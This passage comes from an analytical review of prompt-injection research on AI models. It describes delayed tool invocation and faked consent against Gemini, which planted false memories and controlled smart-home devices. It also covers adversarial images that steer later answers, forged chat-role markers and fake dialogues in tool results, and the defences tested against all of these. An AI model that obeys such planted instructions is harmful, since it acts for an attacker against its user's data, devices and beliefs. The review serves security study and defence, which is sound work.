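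The demonstration only brought a private document into the user's own chat. Google had already blocked the use of image links to send chat text to outsiders, so the attacker had no obvious way to collect the document. Embrace The Red described the security impact as "limited" for that reason, but warned that it would become high if someone found another way to send data out, or if Google gave Gemini tools that could write as well as read. Google had confirmed that it was tracking the issue, but Rehberger did not know how the company planned to respond.

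### False memories after an ordinary reply

Google soon gave Gemini a tool that could write facts about the user to a persistent memory, at first only for paying subscribers. Rehberger subscribed in the autumn of 2024 to test it. Gemini generally did not call the memory tool while processing untrusted content, but his February 2025 report, *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, describes how he got round this with the same delay.

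| Step | What happened in the chat | Could a planted instruction reach the memory tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1, user | Uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary | No, because untrusted content has just arrived |
| Turn 1, Gemini | Gives a normal summary, adds a condition about the user's next reply, and offers to say more about Einstein | No |
| Turn 2, user | Accepts the offer | Yes, because this turn brings in no new document |
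| Turn 2, Gemini | Saves false facts about the user | Yes |

Gemini saved, among other things, that Rehberger was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. He then asked Gemini his age to confirm that the false entry affected its answers.

The 2024 attack was triggered by whatever the user asked next. This attack also supplied a question for the user to answer, which made a suitable reply very likely. Gemini had copied the condition into its own summary, as could have happened in the travel-plan example, so a rule based on u_j would also have to treat text derived from an untrusted source as untrusted.

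Rehberger attributes the failure to Gemini treating the user's "yes" as a direct instruction to save the memory. That may be right, but consent can't fully explain it. His planted condition could be met by a refusal as well as an agreement, although he demonstrated only the agreement, and in the 2024 version an unrelated request was enough. In every version, the user had sent a new message and the restriction had lapsed. An outsider can't tell how much of the failure came from the model misreading the reply and how much from the surrounding software no longer blocking the call.

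A careful user could have caught the attack at two points. The condition was visible in the summary, and Gemini showed a notice with a link to the saved entries whenever it used the memory tool. Rehberger advised subscribers to review their saved entries regularly, and advised Google to ask for confirmation before storing anything new.

Rehberger had reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024. Google rated it an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact. Rehberger replied that the impact on an individual could still be significant, because a false memory may influence later conversations and decisions. These positions are compatible, because a company rates a flaw across all its users, most of whom will never open a hostile document and then keep chatting about it, while Rehberger was describing what happens to somebody who does. A false entry about a user's health could do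 real damage even if it happened to very few people. He also expected the likelihood to grow as models handle longer contexts and planted text becomes harder to spot in long replies, though neither side gave figures.

The OECD's AI incident monitor, in an AI-generated entry titled *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory*, classes the case as a hazard rather than an incident because the attack had occurred only in controlled research. Google's view of such reports may have shifted a little since then. Its October 2025 bug bounty programme excludes prompt injection itself but, according to SecurityWeek, covers attacks that modify a victim's account or data, which would seem to include planting a false memory. Rehberger promised to amend his post if Google fixed the flaw, but he had not done so by February 2026.

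### Fourteen scenarios against Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) greatly extended the technique. They tested Gemini's web app, its mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, which at the time used models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro. The planted text was usually the title of a calendar invitation or the subject line of an email, so the attack again used no image. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, although a user who hid invitations from unknown senders would be harder to reach.

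These assistants divide their work among several agents. One model, the orchestrator, talks to the user and decides which agent to start, with separate agents for the calendar, email and smart-home devices. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent's context stays private. These safeguards are meant to keep a hostile invitation read by the calendar agent from reaching the agent that controls the windows. But the calendar agent's results include the titles of the user's events, so text planted in a title reaches the orchestrator as ordinary output.

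At turn 1 the user asked about upcoming events, and Gemini read out the list. At turn 2 the user thanked it, and the orchestrator started the smart-home agent, which opened a window in the apartment. The same two turns also switched on a boiler and the lights. On Android phones, where Gemini can launch other apps, they opened a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location and joined a Zoom call that streamed the user's video to the attacker. In another test, two invitations together sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. Chang and colleagues would call this a multi-payload attack, since neither invitation was enough by itself.

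Nassi and colleagues rated the risk of each scenario with a method adapted from car security. It combines the severity of the worst consequence with a score for likelihood. They then estimated what the ratings would be if Google adopted a set of defences that they proposed:

| Scenarios | Rating | Estimate with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Video streaming, opening windows, theft of email data, a self-spreading worm | Critical | Medium |
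| Theft of meeting data, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Offensive messages, switching on the boiler, switching on lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting calendar events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation through false memories | Low | Very low |

The paper's main finding is that 73% of the threats carry a high to critical risk. Ten of the 14 threats have those ratings, which is 71%. The higher figure probably counts the Zoom scenario twice, because the researchers carried it out by two routes. More importantly, the paper describes no separate experiment for three of the 14 threats. The researchers credit the memory attack to Rehberger and do not repeat it, and they present phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks that did work. One of these three threats has the top rating and another has the second highest. Email theft is rated critical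 based on a test that sent out one email's subject line.

"Likelihood" also has a special meaning here. It is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and how much the user has to do. A higher score means an easier attack. By the paper's description, most of the attacks score

$$\frac{3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2}{6} = 2.5$$

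which is just above the threshold of 2.4 for "very likely". None of the six scores is the share of attempts that succeed, and none reflects how many people are trying. The number measures how easy the attack is to mount. This helps to explain how Google could call the memory attack unlikely while Nassi and colleagues scored it as very likely. They still gave it the lowest risk rating of the 14, because they judged its impact to be negligible. (Elsewhere the paper calls the same impact minor, which under its own scheme would make the risk medium.)

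The estimate for a defended system is based on the assumption that an attacker would need a cluster of graphics chips, expertise in AI, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of work. These requirements lower the average of the six scores to 7/6, or 1.17, which is just low enough to count as "unlikely" (the threshold is 1.2). One more point on any score would make the attacks "moderately likely" and raise the six most serious scenarios from medium to high.

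Nassi and colleagues ran every experiment on their own accounts and reported the results to Google on February 22, 2025. Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a June 26 statement, which Nassi and colleagues also published on their website, Google described three changes: wider use of confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google said that these changes had reached all users before the research became public, and that it had tested them by rerunning the original attacks with many variations. It gave no success rates from before or after the changes. Google also called the techniques "theoretical", although the attacks had opened real windows through a product on sale.

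Some of these defences were not entirely new. In June 2025 Google had listed five layers of protection for Gemini, including classifiers and user confirmation. Nassi and colleagues say that when they ran their tests, the listed protections either did not work or were not yet in place.

### Faked consent on the voice assistant

SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, later checked whether the fixes worked. Its report *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) covers Gemini's voice assistant, which can read out notifications from WhatsApp, Slack, text messages and other apps, so anyone who can send the victim a message can put text into Gemini's context. Voice also suits a delayed attack because Gemini turns on the microphone whenever it asks a question, and people tend to answer.

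The original technique no longer worked. When a planted instruction tied an action to an ordinary later reply, Gemini refused in every attempt. SafeBreach does not give the number of attempts, so the true success rate is uncertain. After 20 failures in a row, for example, a rate as high as 14% would still be plausible. But the result fits Google's account of its changes.

SafeBreach then worked out by trial and error what the new defence seemed to check. The window opened if the user said yes when Gemini asked whether to open it, but not if the "yes" answered something else. Google had apparently stopped relying on when the untrusted content arrived and begun to check whether the last exchange amounted to permission. This is a better test because it is about what the user wanted, but it relies on the text of the conversation, and an attacker who controls Gemini's output can write part of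 that text.

In the new attack, Gemini's output contained a harmless question and a request for permission that the user did not notice or could not understand. The user answered the harmless question, but the software treated the answer as a reply to the permission request, so the record differed from what the user understood. SafeBreach calls this "Fake Context Alignment". The conversation was again real and brief, and the planted content was text, not an image. SafeBreach does not specify the model version in its post.

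With this method SafeBreach regained most of the abilities Google had blocked, including control of smart-home devices and the Zoom stream. Part of the Zoom route was simulated, because the researchers had set up the test phone so that a web address led to their own server. They also made Gemini save a false name for the user and schedule a task to read the user's recent messages every evening. Gemini's memory is tied to the Google account, so a false entry planted through a phone could also affect the user's tablet or smart speaker.

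SafeBreach says that in the "Invitation" research, delayed tool invocation had failed to write to Gemini's memory or schedule recurring actions, and it suspects that Google applied a stricter check to those actions. The 2025 paper does not mention this failure and says only that Rehberger had already demonstrated the attack. Google may have tightened the memory tool after his report, or his uploaded document may have worked where a calendar invitation did not. In either case, his success in late 2024 is poor evidence that the same attack worked against Gemini a few months later.

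SafeBreach reported the new attacks on August 17, 2025, less than two months after Google's statement on the previous ones. On November 14 Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped them. SafeBreach published the details in June 2026.

The speed of the bypass is evidence against the optimistic estimate in "Invitation", although Google's defences were not exactly those the paper had proposed. SafeBreach needed neither a cluster of graphics chips nor inside knowledge of the safeguards. Even if we assume that its attack took an expert several months to develop, it scores as "likely" on the paper's own scale. With standard equipment, constant opportunity, a known contact address and a frequent user action, its average is 11/6, or 1.83.

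Google no longer speaks of a final fix for indirect prompt injection, which Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, calls "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Gavish, who works on Google's AI security team, describes a cycle in which the company catalogues each new attack, generates variants of it and retrains its classifiers on them. Google can change fixed rules, such as limits on which tools may follow one another, faster than it can retrain a model. A classifier trained on variants of known attacks should catch close relatives of the SafeBreach technique, but it is less sure to catch a method that nobody has reported yet.

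### Looking for real attacks

Each of these demonstrations shows that an attack worked in a particular product on a particular date. None of the reports gives a success rate for the attacks that worked, and a video of one success doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. The researchers also took the victim's role, so they always sent the reply that the attack needed. Real users might ignore Gemini's question, notice the odd sentence in the summary or close the chat.

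In April 2026 Google reported on a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Software looked for typical phrases, Gemini classified the matches, and people reviewed the results. Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions meant to guide or deter AI readers. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, mostly in crude ways, and Google found no significant use of the data-theft techniques published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the starting number. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint published similar findings the same week, as Help Net Security reported in *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

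We can learn little about delayed attacks on Gemini from a crawl of public web pages, because the demonstrations used emails, calendar invitations, uploaded documents and phone notifications, which such a crawl doesn't cover. A search for typical phrases may also miss an instruction that reads like an ordinary condition.

Outside research, companies have tried to plant memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) found hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on commercial websites. Clicking one opens an assistant with a prepared prompt that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The aim is the same as in Rehberger's memory attack, but the method is simpler because the instruction arrives in the user's own message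 as soon as they click and does not need to wait for a later reply. Microsoft's count does not show how many of these attempts changed an assistant's memory.

None of these sources documents a criminal or commercial use of delayed tool invocation against Gemini users. Google is in the best position to look for one, because it could count how often Gemini changed its memory or started a device shortly after reading a stranger's text, and how often the user then undid the change. Gavish describes simulated attacks on Gmail and Docs with each defence switched on and off, but gives no success rates for them and no figures from real accounts.

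## An image that changes answers many turns later

The attacks on Gemini used planted text, which a careful reader could have found. An attacker can instead alter an image's pixels so that a model follows an instruction that isn't written anywhere in the image. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) showed that such an image, or an altered sound clip, could steer the rest of a conversation.

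In an attack called dialog poisoning, an innocent user asked the model to describe an image whose pixels an attacker had altered. The altered pixels made the model state the attacker's instruction in its reply. The reply became part of the conversation history, and the model followed the instruction in later turns. One image made LLaVA talk like a pirate, and a sound clip made another open model, PandaGPT, mention Italy in its answers. Both models could still answer questions about the image or sound clip.

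These early demonstrations had obvious weaknesses. The user could read the instruction in the first reply, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not try to keep the alterations small. The attack required white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights, and they published individual examples without success rates. The demonstrations used real conversations, but none included harmless chat before the attack.

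### A picture with two aims

Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, designed an attack that the model's first reply doesn't reveal. The attacker alters an attractive picture too slightly for people to notice and posts it online. A user downloads it and shows it to a multimodal model, which answers normally, even after the chat moves on to other subjects. When the user later asks which stock to buy, the model recommends the one the attacker chose.

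The attacker has to alter the pixels so that the model answers normally at first and gives the target answer once the user raises the chosen topic, however many turns later. For example, if the user first asks where the picture was taken, the model should name the right place. If the attacker alters the image only to produce the target answer, the model tends to give it too early, in reply to unrelated questions, and the user becomes suspicious.

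The image can affect the twenty-seventh reply as directly as the first because it usually stays in the context for the whole chat. The "memory" in the attack's name refers only to the image staying there.

Defenders have less to detect here than in the Gemini cases. The picture contains no instruction that a text filter could read, and the early replies don't need to contain one either.

Schlarmann and Hein tested three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. They used two sets of 20 images and four targets:

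| Topic that triggers the attack | Images | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 20 striking but little-known landmarks | GameStop |
| Elections | The same 20 landmarks | The National Freedom Party |
| Cars | 20 everyday photographs from COCO, a public collection | The Apple iCar, which does not exist |
| Phones | The same 20 photographs | The Motorola Moto G56 |

The longest test conversations had 27 turns: a question about the picture, 25 unrelated questions and the trigger. Some put more than 10,000 tokens between the image and the trigger. The unrelated questions were written in advance, but the model wrote its own replies, so the attack took effect after real conversation. Two of the three sets of questions were not used to make the images. One of these was a continuous discussion of holiday plans, which tested whether the attack could interrupt a chat that already had a subject.

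### Counting a success

An attack that makes the model recommend GameStop in every reply would score perfectly if researchers checked only the last one. Schlarmann and Hein therefore use a combined measure:

$$\text{combined success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,b_j$$

Here n is the number of images. For image j, a_j is 1 if the reply to the trigger contains the target and no refusal or competing product, and b_j is 1 if no earlier reply mentions the target. Each is otherwise 0. The product is 1 only when both conditions hold.

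Suppose that a test of 20 images gave these results:

| | No earlier leak | Earlier leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target answer at the trigger | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Some other answer | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The model gave the target answer for 14 of the 20 images (70%), but in three of those chats it had already mentioned the target. Counting those three as failures, the attack succeeded for 11 images (55%).

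Software checks both conditions by searching for keywords. To test this method, Schlarmann and Hein showed four people 56 replies from conversations that the software had counted as successes. The participants agreed with the software about the target in every case and judged 95.2% of the earlier replies helpful. This shows that the counted successes are real, but it doesn't measure how many the software missed. In one conversation, Qwen3-VL recommended an Apple iMac as the user's new car. The image had plainly affected the answer, but the software counted the attempt as a failure because the exact target was missing.

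The keyword search also misses odd behaviour that does not mention the target. After seeing an altered picture of a landmark in Seville, Qwen2.5-VL told a user asking for help with email that it could not organise an inbox using the picture. In another chat with the same picture, it answered a general question about European holidays by suggesting Seville. Both chats pass the test for earlier leaks, though an attentive user might have wondered whether the picture was affecting the replies.

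### How often it worked

The attack had some success with every model and every target. Schlarmann and Hein plot the success rates by turn and call them substantial, even in long conversations. Qwen3-VL was generally harder to attack than the older Qwen2.5-VL, and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 was usually the most vulnerable in tests with questions on mixed subjects. Each rate comes from only 20 images, so a measured 50% would be compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%.

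The models often supported the recommendation with invented reasons. Qwen2.5-VL praised the safety features and fuel efficiency of the non-existent iCar at length. Such detail could make the advice more convincing, but the experiment measured only what the models said, not whether anyone believed it. It therefore does not establish the claim that the attack makes large-scale manipulation of users feasible.

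For comparison, Schlarmann and Hein adapted their own single-turn attack from 2023, designed only to produce the target answer, and tested it on Qwen3-VL with the stock target. It failed almost completely after the first turn, partly because the target leaked into unrelated replies. Adding the aim of normal behaviour greatly reduced the leaks, but the attack still worked only in very short conversations. To work in longer ones, the image has to be made with later turns in mind. A model's resistance to older, single-turn image attacks in a long chat is therefore weak evidence that it will resist this one.

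Real users will not phrase their questions as the attacker expected. When Schlarmann and Hein reworded both the question about the picture and the trigger, the success rate fell only slightly. They also tested images made for Qwen3-VL on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from the same family, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. The stock attack worked about as well on these as on the original. A company that builds an assistant on a public model may therefore inherit the weakness, even if it keeps its own weights private.

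### Which models an attacker can reach

The attacker still needs white-box access to the base model. Schlarmann and Hein describe attacking models available only through an interface as an open challenge, and in other tests, slight image alterations meant to carry commands have failed to transfer to commercial models. All of Schlarmann and Hein's chats contained a single low-resolution image, so it is unknown whether a second upload would weaken the effect.

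The average success rate may still understate the danger to users of a vulnerable model, because an attacker can try many pictures on the public base model and post only those that work. The attack then depends on the user showing the picture to a model from the right family, keeping the chat open and raising the right topic, which the attacker cannot control.

Making a model produce a specific message seems to be much harder than disturbing its answers. *VisInject* (2026) describes a test of image alterations meant to work across many images and questions. A judge found 19 confirmed or partial injections among 6,615 test pairs, about 0.3%. In every confirmed case, the image was a type of screenshot that suited the injected message, such as a screenshot of code for a web address.

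Making a model mistake one picture for another is easier, and it works on commercial models. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered pictures using only open models, and commercial models then described something other than what the pictures showed. The effect occurs in a single turn, but it can last if an assistant stores the picture.

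Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, tested this on assistants that save images and text from past sessions and retrieve them when a related question comes up. The attacker alters a picture before the assistant stores it, without access to the assistant's models or memory. The earlier conversations came from a benchmark. With GPT-4o answering, the attack succeeded in an average of 61.6% of tests across five memory systems. The rate was 67.9% when the researchers instead replaced the original picture with the one the altered version was meant to resemble.

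In another test, where the stored picture introduced a new topic, success rates ranged from 48.8% for GPT-4o-mini to 81.3% for GPT-4.1, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. Most of these rates are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests they are based on as few as 16 questions per model, too few to rank the models.

Bouzidi and colleagues' attack can make an assistant give false answers to any later question about what a picture showed. It has no trigger topic and does not dictate a specific sentence. A false answer could be worse than bad advice about phones for a user who relies on the assistant to remember whether a meal contained an allergen. But the work does not show that an attacker without the weights could make a commercial model recommend a chosen stock 25 turns later.

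### Dropping the image from the context

In *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the original attack depends on the image staying in the context. They reused Schlarmann and Hein's images and targets on Qwen3-VL-8B, and when they hid the altered image from the model just before the trigger, the success rate was 0%.

They then made new images meant to keep affecting answers after being removed, and these often worked. This is possible because a model computes internal states for every token in a conversation and stores them in a key-value (KV) cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. The states for turn 2 depend on everything in the conversation up to that point, including the image. If the software later deletes the image but keeps those states, some of the image's influence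 remains.

| What happened to the image before the trigger | Targets | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, image hidden at the trigger | All four | 0% |
| New attack, image hidden at the trigger or straight after turn 1 | Stock, party | About 80–90% |
| The same | Car, phone | About 40–60% |
| New attack, chat replaced by a summary written while the image was visible | Stock, party | 89% |
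| New attack, image hidden after turn 1 and chat later replaced by a summary | Stock, party | 70% |

In the last two rows, the software shortened a long chat by keeping only the system prompt, the model's own summary, and their cached states. An attempt counted as a failure if the summary mentioned the target, so no successful attempt relied on the summary naming it. These two rates are optimistic because Dobre and colleagues made three versions of each image and counted the one that did best on the test conversations. Choosing one version per image for all conversation lengths gave 85% and 68%. Some attacks also damaged the chat. When they also required a coherent summary, a coherent recommendation and no failed replies along the way, the rates fell to 64.4% and 56.8%.

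In one experiment with the stock target, the longest-lasting attack still worked for 85% of the landmark pictures after 100 turns, again with the best of three versions. The average over all versions was 42%. On a second model, Gemma-4-12B, the attack succeeded in more than 90% of chats with up to three harmless turns and in 73% after six. Most of Gemma's layers can attend only to the last 1,024 tokens, so a short attention window is not enough protection.

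Dobre and colleagues found that the harmful influence was in the cached states, not in the text. When they kept the words of a conversation the same but recomputed the cached states with the unaltered picture, the target answer never appeared. When they combined the words of a normal conversation with cached states computed from an altered image, the target answer appeared in 57% or 92% of the cases where the full attack had worked, depending on which removal the image had been made to survive.

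A developer who wants to drop an untrusted image should therefore also discard the states computed after it arrived and rebuild them from the remaining text. This takes extra computing time, and Dobre and colleagues cite evidence that it can lower accuracy on long reasoning tasks. The user also has to upload the picture again to ask another question about it. Rebuilding would not have stopped the dialog poisoning of 2023 either, because the instruction was in the words of the model's first reply, which would stay in the history after the image was gone.

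Dobre and colleagues had white-box access and did not test whether their images transfer to models whose weights an attacker cannot obtain.

### Altering the image before the model sees it

A slight alteration depends on a precise pattern of pixel values. Resizing the picture, blurring it or compressing it as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, can disturb that pattern while leaving the picture recognizable. Neither Schlarmann and Hein nor Dobre and colleagues tried this on their images, so the evidence comes from related attacks.

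The method often works well against attackers who do not expect it. In Bouzidi and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, blurring cut the average success rate of false memories from 35.9% to 15.6%, and JPEG compression cut it to 18.8%. Having a language model check the captions before storage made no difference, because captions that describe the wrong picture read as naturally as accurate ones.

Small changes to the image give less predictable protection. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), shrinking the image by a tenth cut a jailbreak's success rate on Qwen-VL from 92% to 10%. But *PrivMark* (2026) covers alterations that people add to their own pictures to stop models revealing private details, and on LLaVA-1.5 these kept 96% of their effect after the same resizing and about half after strong JPEG compression. Harmful alterations might be just as durable.

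Visible text may also survive compression better than a faint pattern. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports that heavy compression lowered the success rate of text injected into images from 47% to 21%, 47% to 24%, and 85% to 65% in three tests. A defence that keeps the user's documents legible will tend to preserve an attacker's text as well.

The protection weakens further when the attacker plans for it. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) examines models in which the attacker has also tampered with the component that links images to language. JPEG compression completely stopped the original image attack, but an attack adapted to the compression succeeded in 82.5% to 93.0% of cases. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that compression also weakened PRAC, an attack that makes an agent choose the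 wrong product on a shopping page. Its success rate on Qwen3-VL fell from 93.3% to 21.6%, but an adaptive version raised it to 53.3%.

Lin and colleagues tested a more elaborate defence called diffusion purification. It adds random noise to the picture, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise, in the hope that the attacker's pattern goes with it. Their agent, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, had to pick a product from a page of five. The attacker altered the photograph of one wrong product, more strongly than in Visual Memory Injection and in a way meant to survive ordinary web processing, but did not know about the defence. The results on 60 attacked pages were:

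| Defence | Correct choices under attack | Accuracy lost on clean pages |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purification | 85.0% | 3.0 points |
| The most protective JPEG setting | 68.3% | 7.5 points |
| The best simple alteration that cost no more than purification | 40.0% | At most 3.0 points |

Purification was far better than simple alterations at the same loss of accuracy. The middle column doesn't fairly compare the two in general, though, because a developer willing to lose more accuracy could use stronger compression.

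Purification can also make pictures unreadable if developers apply it carelessly. Purification tools usually shrink the picture to the small size their image-generating model was built for. On photographs in which the agent had to read text, this lowered accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. When Lin and colleagues kept the original resolution and purified the picture in overlapping tiles, accuracy fell by only 4.0 points. That result required a vote over 20 separately purified copies of each photograph. Each copy took 1.41 seconds, so a user would wait about 28 seconds per upload unless the copies were processed in parallel.

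## Injections that cite or fake an earlier conversation

In Visual Memory Injection, the harmless turns come after the attacker's image and don't strengthen the attack. Other attackers send their instruction late and present it as a continuation of the conversation, citing an earlier exchange that is either real or invented. Both tactics raise the question of whether harmless conversation makes a model more likely to obey a later injection.

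### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Both give an agent simulated tools and plant the attacker's instruction in a tool's output. AgentDojo covers office work, Slack, banking and travel. Each case pairs a user's task, such as adding up a month's spending, with an attacker's goal, such as transferring money to the attacker's account. The benchmark records separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

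In InjecAgent's 1,054 cases, the attacker tries to get the agent to do direct harm or steal data. Rashidi (2026) points out in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* that the injection always arrives with the result of the first tool call. GPT-4 followed the injection in 24% of cases. The user doesn't chat with the agent first in either benchmark, so researchers have to add a conversation to study its effect.

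### Citing a real conversation

In *ContextLure*, the attacker has read-only access to a harmless conversation, for example through a malicious plugin, and then places a single message in an email, web page or tool result that the agent will read. The message cites a fact from the conversation to justify an action the user never authorised. If the user had mentioned a failed transfer, the message might present a payment to the attacker as a way to complete it. The attack requires a lot of access, and reading the conversation already breaches the user's privacy, but the injection would also let the attacker act through the agent.

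Han and colleagues simulated the conversations. They took customer-service and other task-based dialogues from public collections, chose those that left the user's problem unresolved, and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write a five-message exchange based on each. They did not give DeepSeek the attacker's goal, so it could not tailor the exchange to the attack. No real user took part, and there were no images. All the attacked models have open weights.

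On Qwen3.5-27B, the attack succeeded in 33.8% of AgentDojo cases, compared with 20.3% for the benchmark's standard injection. On InjecAgent, the rate rose from 40.8% to 87.3%. The abstract mistakenly gives the AgentDojo success rate as 67.4%, which the main results table lists as the share of cases in which the agent completed the user's task under attack.

Two other models showed a similar increase on AgentDojo, from 23.9% to 41.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 10.5% to 20.0% for MiniMax-M2.7.

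### Did the conversation cause the increase?

The new injection differs from the standard one in at least two ways. It cites the conversation, and its wording sounds urgent or important. Either difference could explain the increase.

Han and colleagues also compared three styles of wording with a plain reference message on the same cases, but the reference again lacked both the cited fact and the stronger wording. On InjecAgent, all three styles raised success by about 40 points or more. On AgentDojo, the style that stressed urgency raised it by 14.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 28.4). The other two styles also drew on the conversation but made almost no difference (−1.4 and +1.4 points), so a cited fact is not enough by itself to raise success.

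A further AgentDojo experiment, which Han and colleagues ran mainly to test defences, partly separates the two ingredients. Without a defence, the success rates were:

| | Plain wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| No cited fact | 24.6% | 38.0% |
| Cited fact | 29.5% | 44.6% |

The stronger wording added 13.4 points without a cited fact and 15.1 points with one. Citing the fact added 4.9 points with the weaker wording and 6.6 with the stronger. Han and colleagues give no case counts or confidence intervals for these figures, so the fact's contribution could be due to chance. If each condition used separate cases, distinguishing 38.0% from 44.6%, the rates for the stronger wording without and with the fact, would take more than 400 cases per condition at the usual 95% level. Their matched comparison on AgentDojo used 74 cases.

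Results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash also suggest that wording matters more. In one set of 272 cases, every message cited a fact and only the wording changed. Across these cases, the success rate rose from about 19% with plain wording to about 48% with the most effective style.

The choice of fact can still matter. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, messages worded in the same style succeeded in 37.5% to 84.0% of cases, depending on how the attacker selected the fact. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the range was only 37.9% to 44.2%.

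None of these comparisons tests the same message with and without the conversation. A precise detail might make a message more convincing even to an agent that had never seen the conversation it came from. To find out whether the history itself helps, researchers would need four success rates:

$$\text{effect of the history} = (S_{11} - S_{10}) - (S_{01} - S_{00})$$

The first subscript is 1 if the conversation is in the agent's context, and the second is 1 if the message cites a fact from it. The first bracket is the benefit of citing the fact when the agent can see the conversation, and the second is the benefit when it cannot. If the two are equal, citing the fact helps just as much when the agent cannot see the conversation.

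### Faking the conversation

An attacker who cannot read the user's conversation can make one up. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) puts an invented seven-turn dialogue inside a single tool result, in which a fake user leads up to the attacker's request and a fake assistant agrees to it. GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues, and the attacker did not know what the real user had asked for. The attack used no images, and no real conversation came before it.

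ChatInject also exploits the markers that chat software uses to label text as coming from the system prompt, the user, the assistant or a tool. Developers train models to give tool results the least authority, so the attack includes forged markers in the tool result to make the model treat the attacker's text as messages from someone with more authority.

Chang, Jun and Lee tested the fake dialogue and the forged markers separately and together. Averaging their results for six open-weight models gives these success rates:

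| Content of the tool result | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary injection | 5.2% | 15.1% |
| Fake dialogue in plain text | 20.0% | 7.7% |
| Ordinary injection with forged markers | 32.1% | 45.9% |
| Fake dialogue with forged markers | 39.0% | 52.3% |

The markers account for most of the increase. In plain text, the fake dialogue raised the success rate on AgentDojo but halved it on InjecAgent. About half of the AgentDojo gain came from one model, Qwen3-235B, where success rose from 17.5% to 60.9%. With the markers present, the dialogue added between six and seven points to the success rate on average, but lowered it for Kimi-K2 on both benchmarks. Chang, Jun and Lee also varied the number of fake turns, which barely changed the success rate, so a long history does not seem to weaken the model's resistance.

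The attack also worked on some commercial models, although their markers are secret. On AgentDojo, adding markers borrowed from open models raised the success rate of an ordinary injection from 6.4% to as much as 40.1% for GPT-4o, and from 8.2% to 37.0% for Grok-3. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, reaching at most 10.3%.

When Han and colleagues tested ChatInject on Qwen3.5-27B, it succeeded in 32.3% of AgentDojo cases and 85.8% of InjecAgent cases, 1.5 points below *ContextLure* on each. The ContextLure attacker had read the user's real conversation, whereas the ChatInject attacker had invented one and forged the markers. The two attacks may work for different reasons, but their similar results make it hard to argue that a real history gives an attacker a large advantage.

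Both papers tested the same kinds of defence. In Han and colleagues' experiment, an injection detector cut the success rate of the strongest message from 44.6% to 6.2%, and a commercial detector, Lakera Guard, cut it to 16.5%. Three prompt-based defences were weaker. The success rate fell to 19.4% when the prompt warned the model about injections, 21.6% when it repeated the user's request, and 27.6% when it marked the outside data. Even against these prompt-based defences, ChatInject succeeded more often than an ordinary injection did with no defence.

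The papers disagree about how detectors affect the user's tasks. Han and colleagues found that the agent completed the user's task more often with the injection detector (28.2%) than without it (18.5%). Chang, Jun and Lee found that detectors badly disrupted the user's tasks, because a single warning removed the whole tool result, including the information the agent needed. They also found that deleting forged markers is unreliable because slightly altered markers still worked.

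### Changing how much a model trusts its sources

A friendly conversation might help an attacker by making the model more trusting. Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *TRUSTMI* by directly changing the model's internal activity. They define trust as willingness to act on a claim the model cannot check. For example, if a user says that a manufacturer has emailed a new specification for some bolts, a trusting reply tells the user to apply the new figure, while a distrustful one tells them to apply it only if the updated sheet confirms it. Both replies are helpful, so distrust here is different from refusal.

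Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 conversations with such pairs of replies. From 1,800 of them, Lasnier and colleagues learned a direction in the model's internal activity that makes trusting replies more likely. They then shifted the activity along it:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

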